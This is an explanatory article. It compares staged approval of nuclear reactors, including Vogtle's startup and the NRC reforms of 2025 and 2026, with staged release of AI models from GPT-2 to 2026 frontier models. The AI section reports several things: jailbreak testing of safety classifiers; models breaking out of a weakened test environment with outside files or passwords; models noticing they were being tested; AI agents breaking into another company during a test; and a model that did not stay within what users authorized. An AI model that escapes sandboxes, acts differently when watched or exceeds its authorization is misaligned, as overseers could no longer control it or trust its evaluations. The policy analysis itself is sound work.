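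| Vermont Yankee, uprate, 2006 | 105, 110 and 115 percent of the old limit | The operator, once the NRC has had 96 hours with the evidence | At least 15 days of holds |
| Darlington 2, Canada, restart, 2020 | Fuel loading, end of guaranteed shutdown, 1 percent, 35 percent | A senior CNSC official | 44 months for the whole project, mostly rebuilding |
| Flamanville 3, France, first startup | First criticality, 25 percent, 80 percent | The French safety authority | 19 months from fuel loading to full power |
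| Olkiluoto 3, Finland, first startup | First criticality and later power levels | STUK | 9 months from first criticality to full power |

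## New reactors and changing rules, 1989 to 2026

French and Finnish regulators still decide when a new reactor may move up to the next power level. The NRC instead makes its main decision before a plant is built, under Part 52, which it issued on 18 April 1989 as an alternative to the two-step process. That same month, its commissioners voted to give Shoreham a full-power license that the owner would never use. Part 52 was meant to settle safety and environmental questions early and to encourage standard designs, according to the NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007).

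### One license and one finding

Under Part 52, objectors to a combined license get their main hearing before the company builds the reactor, so nothing is radioactive yet. Since the NRC is licensing the operation of an unbuilt plant, it attaches a list of inspections, tests and analyses to the license, each with its own acceptance criterion. For example, the owner might have to measure the flow from an emergency water tank and show that it meets a stated minimum.

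By law the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the license requires. The NRC must find that the plant meets all of them before it operates. The industry calls this the 103(g) finding, after the section of the regulations that requires it, 52.103(g).

Vogtle 3's license began with 875 entries, 819 from the standard design and 56 specific to the site, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*. Amendments merged some entries, removed duplicates and changed the content of others, which left 398 by July 2022. For each one, the company sent a notice explaining how it had done the work and why the result passed. NRC staff read every notice and rejected those that explained too little, but inspectors checked the work itself for only a selected sample of items. The one major hold that the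 regulator releases in the modern process therefore still depends largely on the owner's evidence.

Southern Nuclear told the NRC on 29 July 2022 that every item for Vogtle 3 was complete. The NRC agreed five days later in *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (Bowman, 2022). Staff had been checking the company's notices for years, and the sign-off sheet shows that the project manager approved a draft of the letter in October 2020. The commissioners had delegated the finding to the staff in 2013, so the most important decision in the reactor's startup did not need their vote. Once Bowman, a staff director, signed the letter, the criteria stopped being legal requirements.

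Objectors can ask for another hearing at this point, but only a narrow one. The Atomic Energy Act requires them to show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and what danger would follow. The owner must explain how it will complete any unfinished items 225 days before it plans to load fuel, mainly so that the public can judge them. A county that doubted its residents could be evacuated, as Suffolk County did, would have to win that argument before construction or show that the plant had missed or would miss an emergency planning criterion.

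### The 5 percent limit becomes a condition

Part 52 has no separate low-power license, though companies that use the older process can still ask for one under section 50.57(c). At Vogtle, the 5 percent power limit was only a condition in the combined license. The NRC allowed each stage to begin "upon submission of the notification" that the owner had finished the previous one.

| What the owner reports | What it may do next |
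|---|---|
| Preoperational tests passed and all criteria met (the NRC must also make its finding) | Load fuel and test with the chain reaction off |
| Those tests passed | Start the reactor and run at up to 5 percent |
| Low-power tests passed | Go up to 100 percent, "but only for the purpose of performing power ascension testing" |
| Power ascension tests passed | Operate normally at up to 3,400 megawatts of heat |

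The owner has to wait for the NRC only for the finding. The agency's internal plan for handling the notices, which Gleaves circulated in *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (2024), includes a model email for the day the pre-critical tests end. According to the email, the company's letter needs no response beyond an acknowledgement. Unit 4's last notice arrived on a Friday evening in April 2024, and by the time Gleaves announced it that Sunday, the plant already had the right to run normally. He also wanted the finance office to know, because the notice started the plant's annual license fees.

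The notice was a short letter that stated the tests were complete but gave no results. Inspectors could see the data only on site.

The license also required a few tests that applied only to the first AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, or to the first three. In a 2019 amendment, the NRC dropped three of these tests for Vogtle because the AP1000s at Sanmen and Haiyang in China had already done them. A later version of the license marks all the testing conditions as removed (NRC).

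### What the tests found at Vogtle

Vogtle 3 was originally due to enter service in 2016, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Vibrating pipe causes delay to Vogtle-3 startup*. It entered service in July 2023, and Unit 4 followed nine months later.

| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC finding | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
| Fuel loading finished | 17 October 2022 | 19 August 2023 |
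| First criticality | 6 March 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| First power to the grid | 1 April 2023 | 1 March 2024 |
| Notice that power ascension tests are complete | 28 July 2023 | 26 April 2024 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |

#### Before the first chain reaction

Vogtle Unit 3 had fuel in its reactor for 140 days before its first chain reaction. In January 2023 Georgia Power reported that a pipe was vibrating during startup testing. The pipe was part of the automatic depressurization system, which lowers the reactor's pressure in an emergency, according to POWER's *Vogtle Unit 3 In-Service Date Slides to May or June*. A company spokesman said the vibration was not a safety issue. While repairing the pipe, workers found problems with a valve, a flange and the flow through the coolant pumps. Tom Fanning, who ran the parent company, described the response as "let's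 not push it, let's fix it," S&P Global reported.

All of this happened after the NRC had found that the plant met its 398 criteria. The finding could still be correct, because a plant can meet every listed criterion and still have a pipe that vibrates. But this shows why a list written ten years earlier can't replace testing the assembled plant. The owner chose to stop, and the license didn't require it to get the NRC's agreement before continuing.

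Testing Unit 3 evidently didn't remove the need to test Unit 4, which had the same kind of fault a year later. Georgia Power told state regulators in its *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) that it was reviewing Unit 3's startup problems and resolving them before Unit 4 reached the same tests, but warned that this would reduce the risk of a repeat, not eliminate it. In February 2024 the company reported cooling system vibrations "similar in nature" to Unit 3's, according to the Associated Press article *Nuclear reactor in Georgia delayed due to vibrations in cooling system* (2024). A faulty motor in one of Unit 4's four coolant pumps had already pushed its completion into 2024, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

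#### On the way to full power

The low-power stage seems to have been very short. The NRC's plan gives 7 March 2023 as the date of Unit 3's notice on the low-power tests, one day after first criticality. Grand Gulf had needed about six weeks. The date may be an error, since the same list gives a 2028 date for one of Unit 4's notices. However, the license set no minimum time at 5 percent power.

The crew then tested the plant at 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent power. It reached full power on 29 May, 84 days after first criticality. At Three Mile Island 1, where the NRC controlled six hold points, it took 85 days from criticality to the release of the final hold. One plant was a new design and the other an old reactor restarting, so the two cases are too different to compare closely. Still, they give no sign that letting the NRC release the holds makes a startup much slower.

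On 9 July, during testing, the reactor shut down automatically from 45 percent power. Falling voltage to the coolant pumps had slowed the flow through the core, and the protection system responded as it should (NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023)). Georgia Power blamed the longer startup on difficulties with the new design's steam and turbine equipment and with component setup. As at Seabrook, these problems were in parts of the plant that low-power tests hardly use.

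The tests didn't catch everything. After Unit 3 entered service, a problem with a pump that feeds water to a steam generator kept it offline for more than a week, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order sets an 18-month deadline for a final decision on any application to build and run a new reactor, and requires the agency to set high thresholds for when it can demand design changes during construction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required the NRC to find faster ways to license very small reactors, called microreactors.

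| Change | Effect on reviews and hearings | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested hearings | Deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the application | Final; applies to cases noticed from 3 December 2026 |
| Designs the Energy or War Department has authorized | Applicants may use those results in an NRC application | Final rule in October; guidance in effect from 23 November |
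| Microreactors (Part 57) | One review, and at most one hearing, for construction and operation together | Proposed in May; the order set a 23 November deadline for the final rule |
| General reactor rules | Some companies could start building once the NRC accepts an application for review | Proposed |

Neither final rule changes the tests an owner must do at 5 percent power or above. Both affect what happens before startup.

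The hearing rule mainly changes when hearings start. They usually waited for the NRC staff to finish their technical review, but will now start as soon as practicable after a judge accepts an objection. Hearings have often taken years, but Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent," according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Under the new rule, objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's finished safety review.

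The NRC also dropped two of its tougher proposals, including limits on representation by people who aren't lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The new schedules don't cover hearings on initial operation under a combined license, so the narrow hearing before fuel loading at reactors licensed like Vogtle keeps its own rules. Small power uprates go on the six-month track.

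#### Microreactors

The microreactor proposal would go further, letting an applicant request the construction permit and operating license together, with a final design and complete operating programs. The NRC considered using the combined license for these plants but decided against it, partly because a hearing on whether the plant had met its criteria "could extend the licensing timeline" (NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026)). The NRC expects it could issue the operating license 6 to 12 months after accepting an application, assuming the application is complete, construction is on time and any hearing moves fast.

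The physics gives this proposal some support, because the NRC's case for low-power testing in the 1980s rested partly on a small fission-product inventory. Vogtle 3 makes 170 megawatts of heat at 5 percent power. Radiant, one of the new developers, is working on a reactor that makes 1 megawatt of electricity, or probably about 3 megawatts of heat. At full power, it would build up less than one-fiftieth as much iodine-131 as Vogtle 3 does at 5 percent, so on inventory alone it would always count as a low-power reactor.

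That argument also relied on strong containment buildings and a well-understood type of core. Microreactor designs vary in fuel and coolant, and companies want to put the reactors in places where nobody would build a large plant. A new design, even for a small reactor, can also contain mistakes that only a test will expose.

#### The general reactor rules

Among many other changes, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a company that met certain conditions begin construction as soon as the NRC had formally accepted its application for review. Applicants could also propose their own alternatives to the existing acceptance criteria, or justify a reactor in a more populated area by comparing the risks and benefits to society. Starting construction early saves time, but the company then sinks money into a design before the regulator has judged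 it, and Shoreham showed how hard it is to reverse a decision after that point.

#### Palisades

Several companies are also trying to restart closed reactors. The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, later decided to reopen it. No American company had restarted a reactor after formally ending its operation. The NRC had no license for restarts, so Holtec asked for amendments and exemptions that would restore its right to operate the plant under the old license. The agency approved them in July 2025, and the plant returned to operating status in August.

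That route limits the hearing to the amendments and excludes most of what the original licensing settled decades ago. Holtec still had to repair the steam generators, and NRC inspectors had to check the plant, before Palisades could return to service. Constellation is using a similar approach at the Crane plant, formerly Three Mile Island 1, and NextEra is working to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020.

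### A test reactor without an NRC license

The Energy Department can authorize some test reactors itself, without an NRC license or hearing. In 2025 it set up a pilot program for reactors outside the national laboratories. In *The Pathway to Licensing*, Farag, Vedros and Smith (2026) described how the route worked for their employer, the Texas startup Aalo Atomics.

The Energy Department's reviewers ask what work the company will do, what could go wrong, which controls prevent it, and whether the staff are ready to start. The NRC asks what a commercial plant needs over its whole life. Aalo at first tried to write one set of documents for both agencies, but they contained more analysis than the Energy Department needed and still weren't organized the way the NRC would want.

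Aalo then narrowed its first reactor to a low-power test, mainly to learn how its fuel and core behave. This made the hazards easier to define and shortened the list of possible accidents. The low-power stage had returned, this time because the developer found it easier to justify. Aalo would need a separate NRC license for a commercial plant.

The October 2026 rule is meant to connect the two systems by letting companies use their Energy or War Department authorizations to help show the NRC that a commercial design is safe. The NRC says it will still review each application independently and that the safety requirements stay the same. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists and others doubted this and worried that classified military data could keep the evidence from the public. Supporters,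 including reactor developers, called the traditional route slow and expensive.

How useful the data will be depends on the test. Running a reactor only at low power can confirm calculations about its core, but it provides little information about steam equipment at full flow, where Vogtle, Seabrook and Three Mile Island 1 all had trouble. Aalo changed its planned fuel from a uranium-zirconium hydride to uranium dioxide during development, and a similar change after a test would make some of the results useless.

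Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Department's role raises the same concern, since it wants these reactors to succeed and also decides whether they may start.

### Safety or delay

Critics of staged approval point to how long American plants take and how much they cost. The NRC suspended Diablo Canyon's first license for about two years and five months. The price of Vogtle's two new units rose from an original $14 billion to more than $25 billion by 2021, according to Utility Dive, and the units were years late. The NRC estimates that its proposed microreactor rule would save the industry and the agency $3.76 billion, or $11.84 billion if it gives more weight to savings far in the future. It estimates that the general reactor rules would save $1.86 billion. Both estimates are drafts, and the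 microreactor figure rises with the number of companies that apply.

The startup stages account for little of Vogtle's overrun. Georgia Power put the cost of the first vibration delay at $15 million a month, according to Modern Power Systems' *Vibrations delay start up of Vogtle 3 NPP*. At that rate, the whole period between the NRC's finding and commercial operation would have cost about $180 million, or under 2 percent of the company's $10.2 billion share of the project. The company also had to get electricity elsewhere, but it calculated the net cost of this for the first half of 2023 at only $4 million, because a plant that isn't running saves operating costs.

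Most of the delay came earlier. State monitors blamed unachievable schedules, failing equipment and unauthorized testing methods that damaged finished systems (ENR's *Vogtle monitors nuke project may not complete until 2024*). Some of the rest surely came from regulation, since the company needed 188 license amendments by July 2022, but it needed them because the design was written into the license, not because power was raised in steps. Critics have a stronger case against hearings, which can delay a finished plant over issues that no startup test will resolve, while interest accrues on billions of dollars.

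The evidence that staged power increases protected the public at Vogtle is limited. The tests found real faults, but apparently none that threatened anyone. The stages did reduce the owner's risk of starting a large reactor with an undetected problem, at little cost. Their value is less clear for a microreactor, because a month's delay costs far more per unit of electricity and an accident could release far less radioactive material.

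#### The demand from AI companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2025 that the push to power AI was undermining nuclear regulation. The executive order lists AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply, and Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's electricity for 20 years. But Congress was pressing for faster licensing before the order, and the developers of small reactors had been asking for it even longer. AI demand has probably sped up a change that was already under way.

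The better-supported part of the charge is about the people doing the reviews. The NRC has been losing staff faster than normal, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows." Senators asked about the danger of skipped steps. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also narrowed the role of its outside expert committee, which had backed Sequoyah's low-power tests in 1979. Unchanged safety standards protect people only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to apply them, and an 18-month deadline gives a smaller staff less time.

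## How AI developers have released models in stages, 2019 to 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI models, so developers have mostly set their own stages. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a model that continues a text from its opening lines. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam.

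In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with a version that had 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI watched for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions to outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. It released the full model after finding no strong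 evidence of misuse.

Each version was a stronger model than the last, so for the public these were capability steps, though OpenAI had trained the largest model before the first release. The Cornell scores supported the last step, since they suggested that the full model would be only slightly more convincing than the one already out. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand what score or amount of misuse would stop it from releasing the next model. It had only promised to discuss its strategy again after six months. Withholding the full model was also becoming less effective, because in August two Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing.

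When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers, so it could expand use in steps and reverse them. Customers joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed the products they built with the model before their public launch. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

### Capability thresholds and a dropped pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set capability thresholds. The developer tests a model for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and if the model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before continuing.

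Capability thresholds are the nearest thing AI developers have to acceptance criteria. But when a reactor misses a criterion, operators stop raising its power until engineers fix the problem, whereas a developer can release a model that crosses a threshold once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Developers have also had trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution.

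Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, and that its tests often gave ambiguous results about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

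The argument about competitors is serious, but it applies to nearly any promise a company makes alone. Anthropic presumably knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its pledge was useful only if the company kept it when they were close behind. American reactor owners don't face this problem at 5 percent power, because the NRC imposes the same limit on all of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview: 50 partners, then 200

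Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, was the first that the company declined to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

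Anthropic gave eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

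The company also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first test them on a less capable model in its Opus series. That is sound engineering, much like testing a reactor's safety system at low power. However, Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to perform.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent the next two months lobbying for access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

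By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This was good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but little evidence about whether thieves could gain access to it through one of 200 organizations, a risk that grows with each new partner. The security requirements addressed that risk, and Anthropic judged whether each partner met them.

Anthropic had another reason to hurry: it expected many other companies to have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Holding back one company's model protects people only until someone else releases something similar, so the defenders' head start would end whatever Anthropic did.

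### Claude Fable 5 and the 18-day suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses. If the classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

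One week earlier the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general access, but now it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise, blocking many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. But outsiders could not have told from the company's April condition, or from its June one, whether Fable 5 met it.

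The evidence was mostly about jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, while a narrow one gets past the filters for a particular task. Anthropic had paid outsiders for more than 1,000 hours of attempts, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. An outside partner reported that Fable 5 refused every harmful request it tried, including those that used 30 publicly known techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first trial. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that perfect resistance is probably impossible and that slow, costly jailbreaks leave time to catch the people using them. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days.

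Fable 5's release also had stages unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to give subscribers access at no extra cost until 22 June and charge separately for it afterward, because the company wasn't sure it had enough computers to meet demand.

#### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

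The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic called the technique a minor jailbreak that had produced only routine defensive work, and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

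| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | The government issues its order; Anthropic turns off both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Amazon report described a real gap in the filters, and officials couldn't know within hours how far it went. Still, if Anthropic's comparisons are right, the order removed a model for something that weaker models on sale that day could also do. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon prompts could check it.

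Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, their findings can't be why the government first stopped the models and then allowed them back. The remaining differences were the new classifier, two and a half weeks of discussion, and Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access to future models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

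Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This was the first hold in this history that a regulator lifted, although the government imposed it after the release. The NRC's 1981 order suspending Diablo Canyon's license listed the checks PG&E had to complete, but the June letter to Anthropic came with no such list. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

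The US government put milder pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

#### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. It would score each one on four questions:

1. How far does it take the attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
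2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and how many attempts does it take to turn into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. The draft scale doesn't yet set the score at which a company must withdraw a model. A finished scale could work like the Level 1 and Level 2 criteria at boiling-water reactors, with only the worst jailbreaks forcing a withdrawal. Anthropic committed only to start on countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

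### One model under several sets of safeguards

In August Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities through security companies and its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 1 September it released improved versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two are again the same model, and the filters Anthropic switches on determine what a customer gets.

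| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Everyone | Vetted organizations, at first only in the United States |
| Finding flaws in software | Allowed | Allowed for vetted defenders |
| Writing code to exploit flaws, or simulating attacks | An older model answers | Fewer restrictions for vetted defenders |
| Biology research | An older model answers | Fewer restrictions for vetted scientists |

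This arrangement lets Anthropic change permitted uses in small steps. Fable 5 blocked most requests to look for flaws, and Fable 5.1 allowed them but still refused to write exploits. Anthropic could test this change with the public while keeping the other restrictions, and could have reversed it within hours. Reactor operators can't do the same, because a core can't run at 50 percent power for one customer and 5 percent for another.

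Before the release, two outside organizations and the testing company Gray Swan tried to break the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported no critical jailbreak. It also judged that the model was still below the next risk level for chemical and biological weapons in its own policy. The tests and the threshold were set out in writing, and Anthropic interpreted the results.

Anthropic loosened one condition before the substitute was ready. In June it had defended storing customer data for 30 days as necessary for investigating jailbreaks, despite the harm to its customer relationships. In September it announced a system that would keep the data on customers' own infrastructure and would be introduced in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Those customers may well be low-risk, but Anthropic removed a safeguard for them while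 relying on a replacement that didn't exist yet. NRC guidance, by contrast, advises against relying on untested equipment.

On 6 October Anthropic divided its program for security professionals into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access. The program had previously offered one level, for less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Security teams could now apply for Mythos at the level that suited their work.

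#### November: fewer blocks

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In September it had claimed that its cybersecurity filters interrupted programmers about 60 percent less often. If the two cybersecurity figures were comparable, the filters would now interrupt users about one-sixth as often as they did on Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

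Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The useful measure is how many harmful requests still get through, and outside testers are in a better position than the seller to find that out. The number of blocks is not enough to judge by, because it falls whether the filter blocks fewer harmless requests or misses more harmful ones.

Three outside groups tested Mythos 5.2 before its release: AISI, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do) and Frontier Design. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

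That is a large improvement, but the new models suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Possible signs of this turned up in as many as 43 percent of the automated behavior checks, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in actual use, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior harder to predict. Reactor engineers also worry about whether a test reproduces real conditions, but a reactor core can't recognize a test and change its behavior in response.

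Mythos 5.2, the strongest Mythos model, remained restricted, but any company with Claude's enterprise plan could use it to scan code and track repairs through Claude Security, without going through the vetting program. About 50 organizations had received the first Mythos model seven months earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and a model that stayed inside

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the Critical level also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

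On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents broke into another company during a test in July. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began releasing the model two days later.

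OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations first and planned to extend it "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers, through its own service and those of Microsoft and Amazon. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. The company planned to widen that group through a program called Daybreak. By November, OpenAI also had GPT-6 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

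OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold well before Astra existed, and it applied the label to its own flagship product despite commercial reasons not to. This counts in favor of writing thresholds early. However, OpenAI was still revising its safeguard rules a few weeks before the release, when the model was finished and customers were waiting. A few days between releases to successive groups of users might be enough to catch a technical fault, but it is too short to learn much about misuse.

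Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. By then three leading American developers had each released a flagship model to a small group first.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of what its users had authorized. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the release entirely. Astra's earlier restrictions had addressed what people might do with the model, but the concern this time was what the model might do on its own, so limiting the release to fewer customers wouldn't have solved the problem. This is the best example so far of a developer keeping a hold in place when it had the power to lift it, even though doing so visibly hurt the company.

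### Who decided, and by what rule

Seven of these steps give enough detail to compare.

| Release | Access and limits | Evidence for the step | Who decided | Was the rule written beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, but only the smaller versions until November | Watch for misuse; outside studies | OpenAI | A promise to review after six months, no criteria |
| Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Flaws found; partners' own security | Anthropic, in talks with the US government | Requirements for partners, no test for widening the group |
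| Fable 5, 9 June | Everyone, with strict filters | Over 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break them | Anthropic | A general condition, no figure |
| Fable 5's return, 1 July | Everyone, with a stricter filter | CAISI's tests; reported technique blocked | US government | No |
| Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Everyone, with fewer blocks | Outside attacks on the safeguards; Anthropic's risk tests | Anthropic | Yes for risk levels, no for how far to loosen the filters |
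| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted organizations; three levels of access from October | Checks on each applicant | Anthropic, partly with the US government | Application rules |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organizations, then paying customers; full cyber abilities for a few | OpenAI's tests against its thresholds | OpenAI | Yes for the threshold; the safeguards were under revision |

Developers have been more precise about when to add safeguards than about when to relax them. Like these developers, the owner of Vogtle 3 released its own holds, but it had written down the expected results in advance, so NRC inspectors could compare them with the measurements. An outside inspector at Anthropic in June would have had plenty of test results, but could have compared them only with a general promise that the safeguards would be strong enough.

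On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next generation of models by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the release, while HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January. The delay was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

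## Proposals and laws for government approval of AI models, 2023 to 2026

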